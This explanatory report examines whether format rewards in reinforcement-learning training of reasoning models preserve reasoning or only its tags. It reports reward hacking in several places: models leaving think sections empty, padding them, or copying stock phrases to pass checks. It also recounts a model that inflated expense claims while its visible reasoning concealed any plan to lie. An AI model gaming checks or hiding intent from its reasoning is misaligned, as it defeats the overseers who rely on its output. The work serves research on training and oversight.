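# Format Rewards and Output Templates: Do They Preserve Reasoning or Only Its Outward Form?

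## What is a format reward, and what could it preserve?

A format reward is a score that a language model earns during training when its output has a required layout. Developers use it mostly with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The layout, or template, can be as simple as a pair of tags around the working, or it can require named sections (the known facts, a plan, a derivation) or numbered steps in a fixed order. Usually a short program checks the output for the required strings and assigns the score. Researchers have tested whether models trained this way still reason inside the template or only learn to produce the tags and headings, and the results are mixed.

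In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and printed the two short format functions they used, adapted from the open-source library Open-R1. The first gives 0.25 for each of four tags that appears exactly once: the opening and closing think tags, and the opening and closing answer tags. The second searches for one continuous stretch of text that holds a think section followed by an answer section, and returns the length of that stretch divided by the length of the whole output. A model that writes 100 characters of preamble before a 300-character stretch earns 0.75 from the second function.

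An output with nothing between its think tags and the number 42 between its answer tags gets full marks for format, although it shows no reasoning. Each tag occurs once, so the tag counter returns 1.0. The pattern-matching function also returns 1.0, because its pattern accepts any run of characters between the think tags, including an empty one, and the match covers the entire output. As printed, though, the pattern allows at most one whitespace character between the think and answer sections, so a page of sound algebra with a blank line before the answer gets no reward from that function.

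Developers know that an empty reasoning section can earn the full reward. Hugging Face maintains the training library TRL, and its unit test for TRL's think-tag reward lists outputs that must score 1.0. One of them has nothing between its tags and is labeled "Empty reasoning" in a comment. But an output without the closing tag gets no reward, as an example in the *TRL documentation* shows.

A format reward checks the outward form of an output, meaning which tags and markers are present and in what order. This differs from substantive structure, in which the reasoning is actually divided into parts that do their stated jobs and depend on each other.

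### How the training works

A chain of thought is the text a model writes as its reasoning before it gives an answer. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes it as a sequence of statements or computations that shows how the model arrived at its conclusion. Developers can teach a model to write one through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

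An outcome reward scores only the final answer, not how the model reached it. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the answer with the known solution. For code, a unit test can accept many different correct programs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a limitation of this reward when training models to answer questions about images. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model used the picture or guessed from the wording of the question.

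Many of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the model writes a group of outputs; DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 16. Each output *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and from the rewards the method computes an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

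Training then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. To keep training stable, clipping limits how far one update can shift an output's probability, and a KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting behaviour. In DeepSeek's runs, the reference for this penalty was a copy of the model that the researchers refreshed every 400 steps. All tokens of an output share the same advantage, so the method reinforces the reasoning and the answer together.

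### Four ways to impose a template

The simplest way to get a model to follow a format is to ask for it in the prompt. DeepSeek's training prompt described an assistant that first thinks and then answers, and specified the tags for each part.

Training on example outputs is more reliable. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three vision-language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on solutions with think and answer tags, and also asked for the tags in the prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning, between 0.6% and 4.8% of outputs still lacked answer tags, depending on the model and the benchmark. A round of GRPO afterwards, with one reward for tags and one for accuracy, cut that share below 0.1% for all three models on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, the share was still between 2.6% and 2.9% after GRPO, and for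 one model it had risen slightly.

Developers can also prefill the opening think tag at the end of the prompt, so that the model begins its output already inside the reasoning section. DeepSeek does this for its distilled models, small models fine-tuned on the outputs of a larger one. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models* (February 2025), lewtun, a member of the Open-R1 team, concluded that DeepSeek probably does so because the fine-tuned model otherwise typically drops the output template and reverts to its earlier behavior. But prefilling interfered with the format reward. The reward function checked only the text the model had generated, which lacked the opening tag, so it was unlikely ever to give the reward even though the reasoning was present. One suggestion in the discussion was to add the missing tag before the check. The team eventually let users set their own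 chat template, the fixed text that the software wraps around each message and that had supplied the tag. Constrained decoding goes further than prefilling by blocking, at every position, any token that would break the output template.

The remaining way is the reward, and here DeepSeek's recipe for its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero became the pattern for others. The company's researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained the base model directly with a sum of two rules:

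Reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward is an outcome reward. The format reward is given for putting the reasoning between think tags, and both count equally. The researchers did not use neural reward models, which learn to grade outputs, for reasoning tasks. They had observed that such graders are prone to reward hacking in large training runs, meaning that the trained model earns the reward through behaviour its designers did not intend. Retraining the grader to keep up would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the training. A fixed rule is harder to fool in that respect, although an empty think section can still pass a string match.

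The researchers limited the format reward to the tags partly because they wanted to see how reasoning develops by itself, without demands on its content. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward as depending only on whether the final answer is correct, and doesn't mention the format term that appears in the formula a few pages later. The researchers evidently did not regard the tags as a constraint on the reasoning. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, though its chains of thought were hard to read.

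Weighting accuracy and format equally gives format a large influence on training. Suppose a group has four outputs: one correct with tags, one wrong with tags, one correct without tags, and one wrong without tags. Under DeepSeek's rule they earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, which gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A wrong answer with tags earns the same reward as a correct answer without them. With weights of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format, the rewards become 1.0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0, and the advantages become about +1.10, −0.88, +0.88 and −1.10. Correctness then determines which outputs training reinforces, and the tags only change by how much. Under either weighting, the best output gets the same advantage whether its think section contains a proof or is empty.

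Not every model learns both rewards together. In the Open-R1 discussion that lewtun started, a colleague reported one informal run of SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct without the usual warm-up phase. The model learned to earn the accuracy reward faster than before, but its format reward stayed at zero, so its answers improved even though it hadn't adopted the template.

Tag rewards were still in common use in late 2026, with widely differing weights. Liu and colleagues used the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for vision-language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, a reference page for its training library, lists a ready-made format function whose default tags are think and answer. PyTorch's documentation for its reinforcement-learning library describes a "standard GRPO convention" in which the format reward is a smaller reward for a wrong answer in a valid answer tag.

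| Source | What earns the format reward | Weight of format | Weight of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reasoning between think tags | 1 | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tag count, and share of the text that fits the pattern | 0.05 each | 1 |
| Perek and colleagues | 0.25 for each of four correctly placed tags | 1 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Think tags and a boxed final answer | 0.1 | 0.9 |
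| PyTorch | A valid answer tag, when the answer is wrong | 0.1 | 1 |

### Why a template might preserve reasoning

Developers give different reasons for rewarding tags, some much more demanding than others. Liu and colleagues keep a small incentive for output that a program can parse because the grader has to find the final answer, a modest requirement that a string match can meet.

DeepSeek's researchers wanted the tags to mark off the model's thinking so that people could interpret and analyse it later. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so for the later model, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. They accepted a slight loss of performance to make the reasoning more readable. Perek and colleagues go further, writing that their combined reward for tags and accuracy encourages the model to "maintain coherent reasoning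 structure". But coherence depends on the text between the tags, which the tag reward does not assess.

Some training methods also need a reliable boundary between the reasoning and the answer. Perek and colleagues calculate the fine-tuning loss separately for the think section and the answer section, because otherwise the reasoning would dominate the loss. In one dataset they cite, the reasoning is on average 150 times as long as the response. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, the reward model graded only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety reward model graded the whole response.

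When a richer template separates the model's facts, plan and derivation, a person can check the plan before reading the algebra, and a training rule can reward a good plan even when the arithmetic is wrong. A content check is a reward based on what a section contains, as judged by a rule or another model. All of this supervision depends on the "plan" section containing the plan the model actually follows. If it doesn't, a reader who approves it is approving text that has no bearing on the result.

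### Three tests for what a template preserves

Suppose a template is used for an easy question, such as how much 12 pens cost if three cost 2 dollars. The template requires a plan, a derivation and an answer.

The first test is whether the section's content is relevant to the question. "I will think carefully and solve this step by step" fills the plan section but could be written for any question, whereas "Find how many packs of three make twelve, then multiply by the price of a pack" is a plan for this particular question. A length requirement would reject an empty section but accept the generic sentence.

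The second test is adherence, or how closely later sections follow earlier ones. A derivation that computes 12 / 3 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8 adheres to the plan about packs. A derivation that finds the price of one pen and multiplies by 12 also reaches 8 dollars and earns the full outcome reward, but it uses a different method from the plan.

Adherence can be checked in the finished text, but it doesn't show that the plan influenced the derivation. The same model wrote both sections in response to the same question, so they may agree because it would have counted packs even without a plan. The third test, causal use, therefore requires an intervention. Researchers change the content of a section, let the model continue, and see whether its later text or answer changes. If they replace the plan about packs with one about the price of a single pen and the derivation still counts packs, the plan had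 no influence. If the derivation switches method, the model used the plan. The answer is 8 dollars in both cases, so an experiment that recorded only answers would miss this effect. Faulty plans are harder to interpret, because a model that overrides one may have read it and noticed the mistake, so overriding it doesn't show that the model ignored the plan.

Liu and colleagues apply the same kind of intervention to images to measure how much a response relies on them. They compute the average log-probability that the model assigns to a response when it has the real image, subtract the average for a blank image, and divide by the absolute value of the blank-image average. A large result means that the response depended on the image. The same calculation could be applied to a plan by blanking it out and measuring how much less probable the derivation becomes.

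However, crude interventions can mislead. When the researchers masked parts of images to provoke wrong answers for training, some outputs were reactions to the damage. Another model inspected 100 responses that their plausibility filter had rejected and found that 30 contained degenerate text and 10 described the mask. Emptying a plan section could disrupt a language model in a similar way, and the change in its output would then reveal little about whether it uses plans. Replacing the plan with a different, equally plausible one is the cleaner experiment.

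## What does a format reward push on, and what does it leave free?

In the earlier question about the price of 12 pens, the template has sections for a plan, a derivation and an answer. Suppose the plan in one output is to count packs of three, while the plan section in another contains only the words "I will think carefully". A string match gives the same score to all outputs that have the required tags in the required order, whatever text is inside them, so the format reward does not favor either plan.

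The GRPO formula makes this exact. Let *F* be the format reward (1 if the output matches the template, otherwise 0), let *A* be the accuracy reward (1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0), and let *R* = *F* + *A*, as in DeepSeek's rule. *A* here is a reward and not the advantage, which the formulas below write out in full. An output's distance from its group's average splits into two parts:

*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*) = [*F*ᵢ − mean(*F*)] + [*A*ᵢ − mean(*A*)]

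Two outputs in the same group with the same outward form have the same *F*, and so the same first bracket. Their advantages can differ only if one answer was right and the other wrong.

### A group of four, before and after saturation

| Group of four outputs | *F* | *A* | *R* | Advantages (*R* minus the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: two have tags, all answers wrong | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
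| Later: all have tags, two answers right | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 2 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| Same, but the first output's plan is placeholder text | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 2 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| Same, but the fourth output drops a tag | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |

The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would turn every ±0.5 into ±1 without changing the order. Some developers leave it out of the group calculation too. In *Magistral* (2025), a paper on its first reasoning models, the French company Mistral computes the advantage by subtracting the group mean from the reward, then normalizes it across a larger batch.

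In the early group no answer is right, and the two outputs with tags get a positive advantage for the tags alone. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, uses the same four rewards to show how GRPO learns from correct answers. The calculation is identical because GRPO uses only the reward values. Since the advantage applies to the whole output, training also reinforces whatever text is between the tags. Over many groups this effect should roughly cancel out, unless outputs with tags also tend to have better or worse plans. This is an inference from the formula and may not hold for a particular model.

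In the second row, the format reward is saturated. Every output earns it, so it raises the mean by as much as it raises each output's reward, and the advantages are the same as with the accuracy reward alone. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the spread unchanged. In the third row, the first output's plan has become placeholder text, but its answer is still right, and it gets the same +0.5. The accuracy reward doesn't penalize this either. As *PAPO* (2026) points out, a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess get identical advantages.

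*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) gives a different account, in which a format reward that saturates early dominates the total reward and dilutes the accuracy signal. Such a reward would dominate the total shown on a training dashboard, but it can dilute the advantages only while some outputs still lack the format, because a reward that is the same for every output in a group cancels out when advantages are computed.

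Some runs never reach full format compliance. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools inside a template of think, tool-call and response tags. The share of outputs in the correct format rose from 4.74% before training to 76.33% after standard GRPO. When the researchers removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share after training was 0%, although average accuracy was almost the same (29.26% against 30.18%). The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which may explain why format compliance suffered, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

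*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) comes closest to testing this argument directly, with a control run that rewarded only format. When each model gave its single most likely output, the starting model solved 67.3% of the test problems, the format-only model 63.7%, a model trained on the correctness reward 78.7%, and a model trained on random rewards 47.7%. The format-only model included an answer line in 99% of its outputs. Its average accuracy over eight sampled attempts was 60.3%, up from 42.5% before training. One plausible reason is that a grader finds more answers when nearly every output has an answer line. The gap between the format-only and random runs also fits the argument, since a format reward stops changing the model once nearly every output earns it, while a random reward keeps changing it. Each control was a single run, so a difference of three or four points could be noise.

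### The penalty for a dropped tag

After saturation, the format reward can still make a correct solution less likely because of its formatting. In the last row of the table, the fourth output is correct but has lost a tag, which lowers its advantage from +0.5 to −0.25, the same as that of the two wrong answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the penalty for a rare slip. Suppose all 16 outputs in a group are correct but one lacks a tag. The standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies the difference, and the faulty output gets an advantage of about −3.87 while each of the others gets about +0.26. *TRiMS* (2026) describes the same effect in groups with only one right answer, where it makes training unstable. Giving the format a low weight doesn't help when only the format varies. A weight of 0.1 makes both the difference in reward and the standard deviation ten times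 smaller, so the advantage is still about −3.87. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a version of this for small extra rewards given to agents at every step. If the small reward accounts for most of the variation in a group, reducing its weight has no effect on the update, but if the reward saturates, its contribution vanishes.

So the format reward has no effect on outputs that follow the template, but it can push hard on one that doesn't. This might explain what a user reported in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*. While training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the user saw the format reward rise quickly and then stop at about 0.96, although supervised fine-tuning taught the same model the format almost perfectly. The user suggested that once every output in a group has the tags, the advantage no longer reinforces them, while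 the KL penalty keeps pulling the model back toward its original behavior, which did not include tags. The model then starts to leave tags out, the advantage reappears, and the model relearns them. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but the user had not tested it, and with four outputs per question, ordinary sampling errors could produce a similar ceiling.

### Adding the format reward or making it a precondition

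When the format and accuracy rewards are added, a correct answer without tags scores no higher than a wrong answer with them. Many developers therefore use the format as a gate, counting the accuracy reward only if the output passes the format check. The simplest gate multiplies the two rewards. In *Magistral*, an output with faulty formatting gets 0 and isn't graded further, while one that passes gets 0.1, plus another 0.9 if the answer is right. *Cell-o1* (2025), which trains a model on puzzles about identifying cell types, gives −1 for an invalid format and otherwise 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

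| Output | Sum, *F* + *A* | Product, *F* × *A* | *Magistral* | *Cell-o1* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, right answer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tags, wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No tags, right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| No tags, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Gating penalizes a correct answer without tags more than addition does. In Mistral's scheme, that answer earns less than a wrong answer with tags, which makes sense if the grader cannot find an answer outside the template. No column distinguishes an output with a real plan from one with an empty plan section, so the format check still does not test content under gating.

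Verma recommends the product for a problem that users often report, in which the format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays at 0. Verma's explanation, that the model takes the easy points and stops there, seems at most a partial one. If all four outputs have tags but wrong answers, the sum gives each output 1 and the product gives each 0, so the advantages are zero in both cases. Accuracy is stuck because no output in the group is right, and switching to the product doesn't change that. The product can also slow the start, because it gives four zeros in the early group from the first table, where the sum at least teaches the tags. Verma also recommends a short round of supervised fine-tuning when every attempt fails, which does address the lack of correct outputs. Verma's own first run stayed at a reward of 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task.

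Gating the easy reward on correctness matters more when that reward competes with the hard one. The NVIDIA team combined a correctness reward with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Models reached the full score for length within about 100 steps, and their correctness dropped at first. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many outputs ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on AIME under GRPO from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong outputs from 2.1% to 29.2%. The same gate would probably help less with a tag reward, because a pair of tags uses only a few tokens, while a length limit takes space away from reasoning.

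### What shapes the text between the tags

If the format reward doesn't determine the content, three other things do. The first is the model's starting habits. Training can only reinforce text that the model already writes some of the time, and when the format and answer rewards score two ways of filling a section equally, nothing systematically moves the model away from the one it prefers. For example, in preliminary runs at both Mistral and DeepSeek, models mixed languages in their reasoning (English, Chinese and Russian in Mistral's case). The outputs were coherent, and neither reward penalized the mixing. It largely went away once Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into other languages and added a reward of 0.1 for using one language throughout.

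The KL penalty is the only standard term that depends on the wording of a plan, because it compares the model's probabilities for every token with those of a reference copy. But it favours familiar wording, which an empty plan can also have. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001. Because its researchers kept refreshing the reference, the penalty slowed changes without tying the model to its original behaviour. Mistral dropped the penalty because its researchers found that the model moved far from its starting point anyway and that the extra copy was not worth the computation. How much the penalty protects reasoning therefore has to be tested, and researchers have varied it directly in work on optional reasoning sections.

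The accuracy reward affects a section's content only to the extent that the content changes the answer. If the plan about packs leads to the right price three times in four and the generic sentence leads to it half the time, outputs with the real plan have a higher average advantage. Training then favours them, even though no reward scores the plan's content. If the model gets the price right either way, which is likely for a question this easy, the real plan has no advantage over the generic sentence. We can infer that required sections should keep their content best on problems that are hard for the model but not out of reach.

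*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports part of this. The researchers cut the reasoning short at points inside the think section and checked whether the models' answers changed. On some puzzles in the ReasoningGym test collection, this made almost no difference. The models could solve many of the tasks without any chain of thought, so training could raise accuracy without shaping the reasoning. Reasoning that affected the answer developed further only on tasks where the reasoning already affected the answer at the start of training.

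Like a saturated format reward, the accuracy reward cancels when every answer in a group is right or every one is wrong. In *PAPO*, the share of training samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Those samples provide no training signal for either the reasoning or the tags.

### Does reasoning that doesn't help fade away?

The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that text that adds nothing to the answer may stay through training because nothing removes it. Its example is a model that recommends approving or denying loan applications and earns reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians. Training reinforces all the text that came before a rewarded recommendation, whether or not it caused the recommendation. Once the model can apply the rule without writing it down, reasoning about income earns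 the same reward as reasoning that mentions nationality, so the text about income remains even though it no longer serves a purpose.

Andy Arditi tested this by forcing the trained model to begin its output with the recommendation. The model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with its reasoning and 73.6% without it, or 81.3% without it when the prompt asked only for a recommendation. Arditi concludes that the model can mostly do the task without the reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation. That may be right, but a drop of 18 to 26 points could also mean that the reasoning mattered in many cases.

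One reader replied that training purely on outcomes would eliminate most useless tokens, and that DeepSeek-R1 reasons at such length because its developers applied no length penalty. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning, but said it amounts to supervising the reasoning process. In the loan task, the model would probably stop writing any reasoning, which would remove even an unreliable clue to how it came to behave as it does. Another reader described a model that filed expense claims and was rewarded for more money but penalized for openly planning to lie. It learned to inflate the numbers while its written reasoning showed no plan to lie, and it continued to inflate them when the reader deleted the reasoning. The reader said the inflation happened at the answer tag, where the model attended to the figures in the prompt.

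Responses can shrink or grow during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO cut the average response to almost nothing by the end of training, leaving short answers without a reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily as it got better at hard problems. Task difficulty probably accounts for much of the difference, but the training method also matters. Standard GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that this pushes outputs with a positive advantage toward stopping earlier. Mistral's researchers changed that division to avoid a length bias. A format reward would preserve the tags even if the text between them shrank to nothing, since an empty section still passes the format check.

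### Where the argument stops

A format check doesn't evaluate what a section contains, but it does control where the section comes, and order can matter a great deal. A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning can only affect an answer that comes after it. If the template put the answer first, the reasoning could only comment on it. Rewarding a template that puts the think section first gives the reasoning a chance to improve the answer, and the accuracy reward can then strengthen reasoning that does. This indirect influence is an inference from how the models generate text, and the format-only control in *Is it RL or Data?* doesn't test it, because that run had no accuracy reward.

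Some format checks also measure length, though they weren't designed to. Under the second function that Zhao and colleagues printed, an output with a 100-character preamble can raise its score from 0.75 to 0.9 by lengthening the matching part from 300 characters to 900, so a model can earn a higher score by padding the think section. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026) rewarded length deliberately, because their model often stopped at the correct answer without explaining it to the student. Their format term scores the length of the explanation and its proportion to the reasoning.

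A length cap has the opposite effect, making the format reward favour shorter reasoning even though the format check doesn't measure length. Developers limit the number of tokens in an output, and an output that reaches the limit before its closing tag fails the format check, however good its reasoning. It usually loses the accuracy reward too, because it stops before giving an answer. If the cap is 1,000 tokens, a correct 900-token solution earns 2 under the additive rule, while a sound derivation that needs 1,200 tokens earns 0.

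*MR. Judge* (2025) trained a multimodal model to grade outputs. After fine-tuning on long reasoning, the accuracy reward improved steadily but the format reward stalled or fell. Most outputs that failed the format check were repetitive or had reasoning that went on too long or never ended. The researchers set the whole reward to zero for any output over the length limit, and the reward rose again. Developers would want to discourage such degenerate text anyway, but the same penalty also applies to a careful derivation that runs out of room. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two remedies from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Developers can leave truncated outputs out of the update, so that the model isn't penalized for tokens that were fine, or apply a penalty that grows gradually as an output nears the limit.

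## How do models fill required tags without reasoning?

Empty and padded sections that pass a format function also appear during training. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, February 2025) lists seven ways in which a model skipped the reasoning its template required. The model was trained on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, yet his statement would be true. So Zoey is the knave and Oliver the knight. A program generates these puzzles, each with exactly one solution, and adding more people makes them harder.

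The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. They used a variant of the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE++ because it did better than GRPO in their tests. An output in the correct format scores +1, and any other output scores −1. If the format is correct, the program then grades the answer: +2 for a full match, −1.5 for a wrong answer, and −2 for a missing or unreadable answer.

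A page of sound deduction and a placeholder followed by a lucky guess therefore both score 3. But a model that writes filler and guesses at random averages about −0.06 on three-person puzzles, which have eight possible answers, and about −0.47 on seven-person puzzles, which have 128. The starting model already solved 40% of three-person puzzles, for an average score of 0.9 in the correct format, but only 2% of seven-person puzzles, for an average of −0.43. If those solutions depended on written working, the answer score favored reasoning over guessing from the start on the easy puzzles but made almost no difference on the hardest ones.

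### Seven evasions and the rules against them

Xie and colleagues saw the evasions under early versions of their format rules and tightened the rules in response. They don't say which rule addresses which evasion, so the second and third columns below are inferences about what string matching can do.

| What the model did | Rule that could catch it | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the think section and answered directly | Each tag must appear once | An empty think section |
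| Put its reasoning inside the answer tag | The answer must fit a fixed pattern of names and roles | Nothing, if the pattern is strict |
| Guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning | Only one answer section | Repeated guesses inside the think section |
| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | No text outside the tags | Nonsense inside the think section |
| Gave the right answer in a form the program couldn't extract | The answer must fit the pattern | Nothing |
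| Went back to thinking after it had answered | Tags must appear once and in order | Nothing |
| Repeated the question or wrote phrases like "thinking process here" | A list of banned phrases, or a comparison with the question | A paraphrase of the question, or a new stock phrase |

The rules work best when a model reasons in the wrong place. If it reasons inside the answer tag, or returns to thinking after a premature answer, counting tags or requiring a strict answer pattern can train it to put that reasoning where the developers want it. When the model doesn't reason at all, as in the guesses and the copied question, the rules detect only particular wordings.

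The stock phrase may have come from the system prompt, which shows the model an example of the layout with the words "reasoning process here" between the think tags. Copying that example almost word for word is an easy way to pass the tag check. Rewording the prompt might remove the phrase, although the model could settle on another.

### Can a rule test for genuine reasoning?

The refined rules require each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, the conclusion to be extractable, and the thinking process to include "genuine reasoning". A short program can check the tags and the conclusion, but it can only approximate a check for genuine reasoning, for example by requiring every character's name in the think section or by rejecting text that overlaps too much with the question. A list of guesses about Zoey and Oliver would pass both checks. Another model could also judge the text,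 but Xie and colleagues describe their reward as purely rule-based.

Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025) give no rule in their paper for checking that reasoning is genuine, and their format score has only two values. Their code repository, which has the same name as the paper, lists one reward file, kk.py, so any such check would have to be there.

One of the paper's sample outputs shows how hard such a test would be. In a five-person puzzle, William says that he and Chloe are both knights. The model writes that it can't yet tell whether Chloe is a knight, then concludes that William can't be one "because it would lead to a contradiction". The conclusion is right, but the contradiction depends on Chloe's claim that Lily is a knight and Lily's claim that William is a knave, and the model hadn't reached either statement. Xie and colleagues label the passage as hesitation and present the output as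 an example of reasoning that emerged in training. A rule that checked for names, length or logical vocabulary would also accept it.

The researchers call their reward system "nearly unhackable". They watched the outputs throughout training and changed the rules when they noticed a new evasion, so the rules cover the evasions they noticed. They don't report how often each evasion occurred before and after the changes, or compare the strict rules with a run under looser ones. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, kept writing blocks of Python code that broke the format, and penalties for that style didn't fully stop it.

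The results suggest that the trained model learned to solve the puzzles. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, and accuracy on eight-person puzzles, which were not in the training data, rose from 1% to 67%. Xie and colleagues also tested for memorization by changing one person's statement or reordering the statements in puzzles the model had solved, then checking how many it still solved. Their memorization score multiplies accuracy on the training puzzles by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after the change. Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy with little or no increase in this score. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own shortest correct outputs, the score rose quickly for a small gain in accuracy. So the reward is hard to earn without solving puzzles, but these tests don't establish whether the model solves them through the text in its think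 section.

### Minimum lengths

Some developers deal with empty sections by requiring a minimum amount of text. In *TwiSTAR*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to recommend products, scoring it +1 if its think section had at least 20 characters and −1 otherwise. Both "thinking process here" and "This is my reasoning." would pass, with 21 characters each. Hugging Face's unit test uses the second as a valid think section. If TwiSTAR's count includes the tags, which take up 15 characters, five characters of text are enough.

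Requiring the section did not by itself make reasoning useful. When Cao and colleagues trained the reasoning model on all their data, the right product was among its top ten recommendations in 6.92% of hard cases, against 7.06% for a model that recommended directly. Training only on cases where the direct model had failed raised this to 7.23%, but that version did worse than the direct model on easy cases (7.35% against 7.60%). The differences are small, but they fit the earlier inference that a required section is more likely to keep its content when the model needs that content to get the answer.

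Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, set a minimum of 100 characters to stop models from writing a few words and then answering. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 18,000 mathematics problems in ten languages. A model could meet the minimum by writing the 50-character sentence "I will think carefully and solve this step by step" twice. The threshold is also uneven across languages, because 100 characters of Chinese can hold considerably more working than 100 characters of English.

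Even so, the format reward seems to have helped. Wu and colleagues report that without it, the models often skipped reasoning steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves, particularly in Thai and Swahili and in a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers don't give rates for these failures. The minimum length is part of the format reward, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the layout. Still, on this evidence a format reward can do more than preserve tags, since a model prone to these failures in Swahili may reason better when rewarded for including a recognizable thinking section.

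### From empty tags to padded ones

*TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* shows what can happen when developers start rewarding length after having no length requirement. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, with a language component of 3 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions about short videos. Most of the 5,496 training questions were about what is visible in the video, and they needed little reasoning.

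When training started directly from the base model and rewarded tags but not length, the model sometimes learned to leave out its reasoning. Every response then had the required tags, but the think tags were empty and the answer tags held one option. The researchers saw similar behavior in Qwen2-VL-2B, another small model, and concluded that this is common in models of this size. The problem went away when they first fine-tuned the model on 16 examples with human-written reasoning, which changed its initial behavior.

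The responses still didn't get longer during training, so Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for length to the format reward:

*F* = 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, *L* / *M*)

Here *L* is the length of the text between the think tags and *M* is the length at which the bonus stops growing. An empty section earns 0.5 and a section of length *M* or more earns 1. The responses became much longer, but some of the added text was what the researchers call "meaningless reasoning", which didn't improve performance and made training much slower. Similarly, in *Logic-RL*, one model's outputs kept getting longer without any gain in accuracy, while another model improved as its outputs became slightly shorter. The two models differed in training settings and data difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

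Zhang and colleagues then made the bonus depend on the answer. A correct answer earns 1 + *F*, a wrong answer earns −*F*, and broken formatting earns −2. A long wrong answer now scores lower than a short one. After this change, responses improved and kept getting longer.

The penalty discourages padding only on some questions. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, its expected reward is

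*p*(1 + *F*) − (1 − *p*)*F* = *p* + (2*p* − 1)*F*

Padding that doesn't change *p* therefore raises the expected reward whenever the model is right more than half the time. At *p* = 0.8, an empty section earns 1.1 on average and a full-length one earns 1.4, regardless of its content. At *p* = 0.3, the averages are 0.1 and −0.1. The rule rewards padding on questions the model finds easy, where extra reasoning is least likely to be needed, and penalizes it on questions the model usually gets wrong. This follows from the formula alone, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure padding separately for easy and hard questions.

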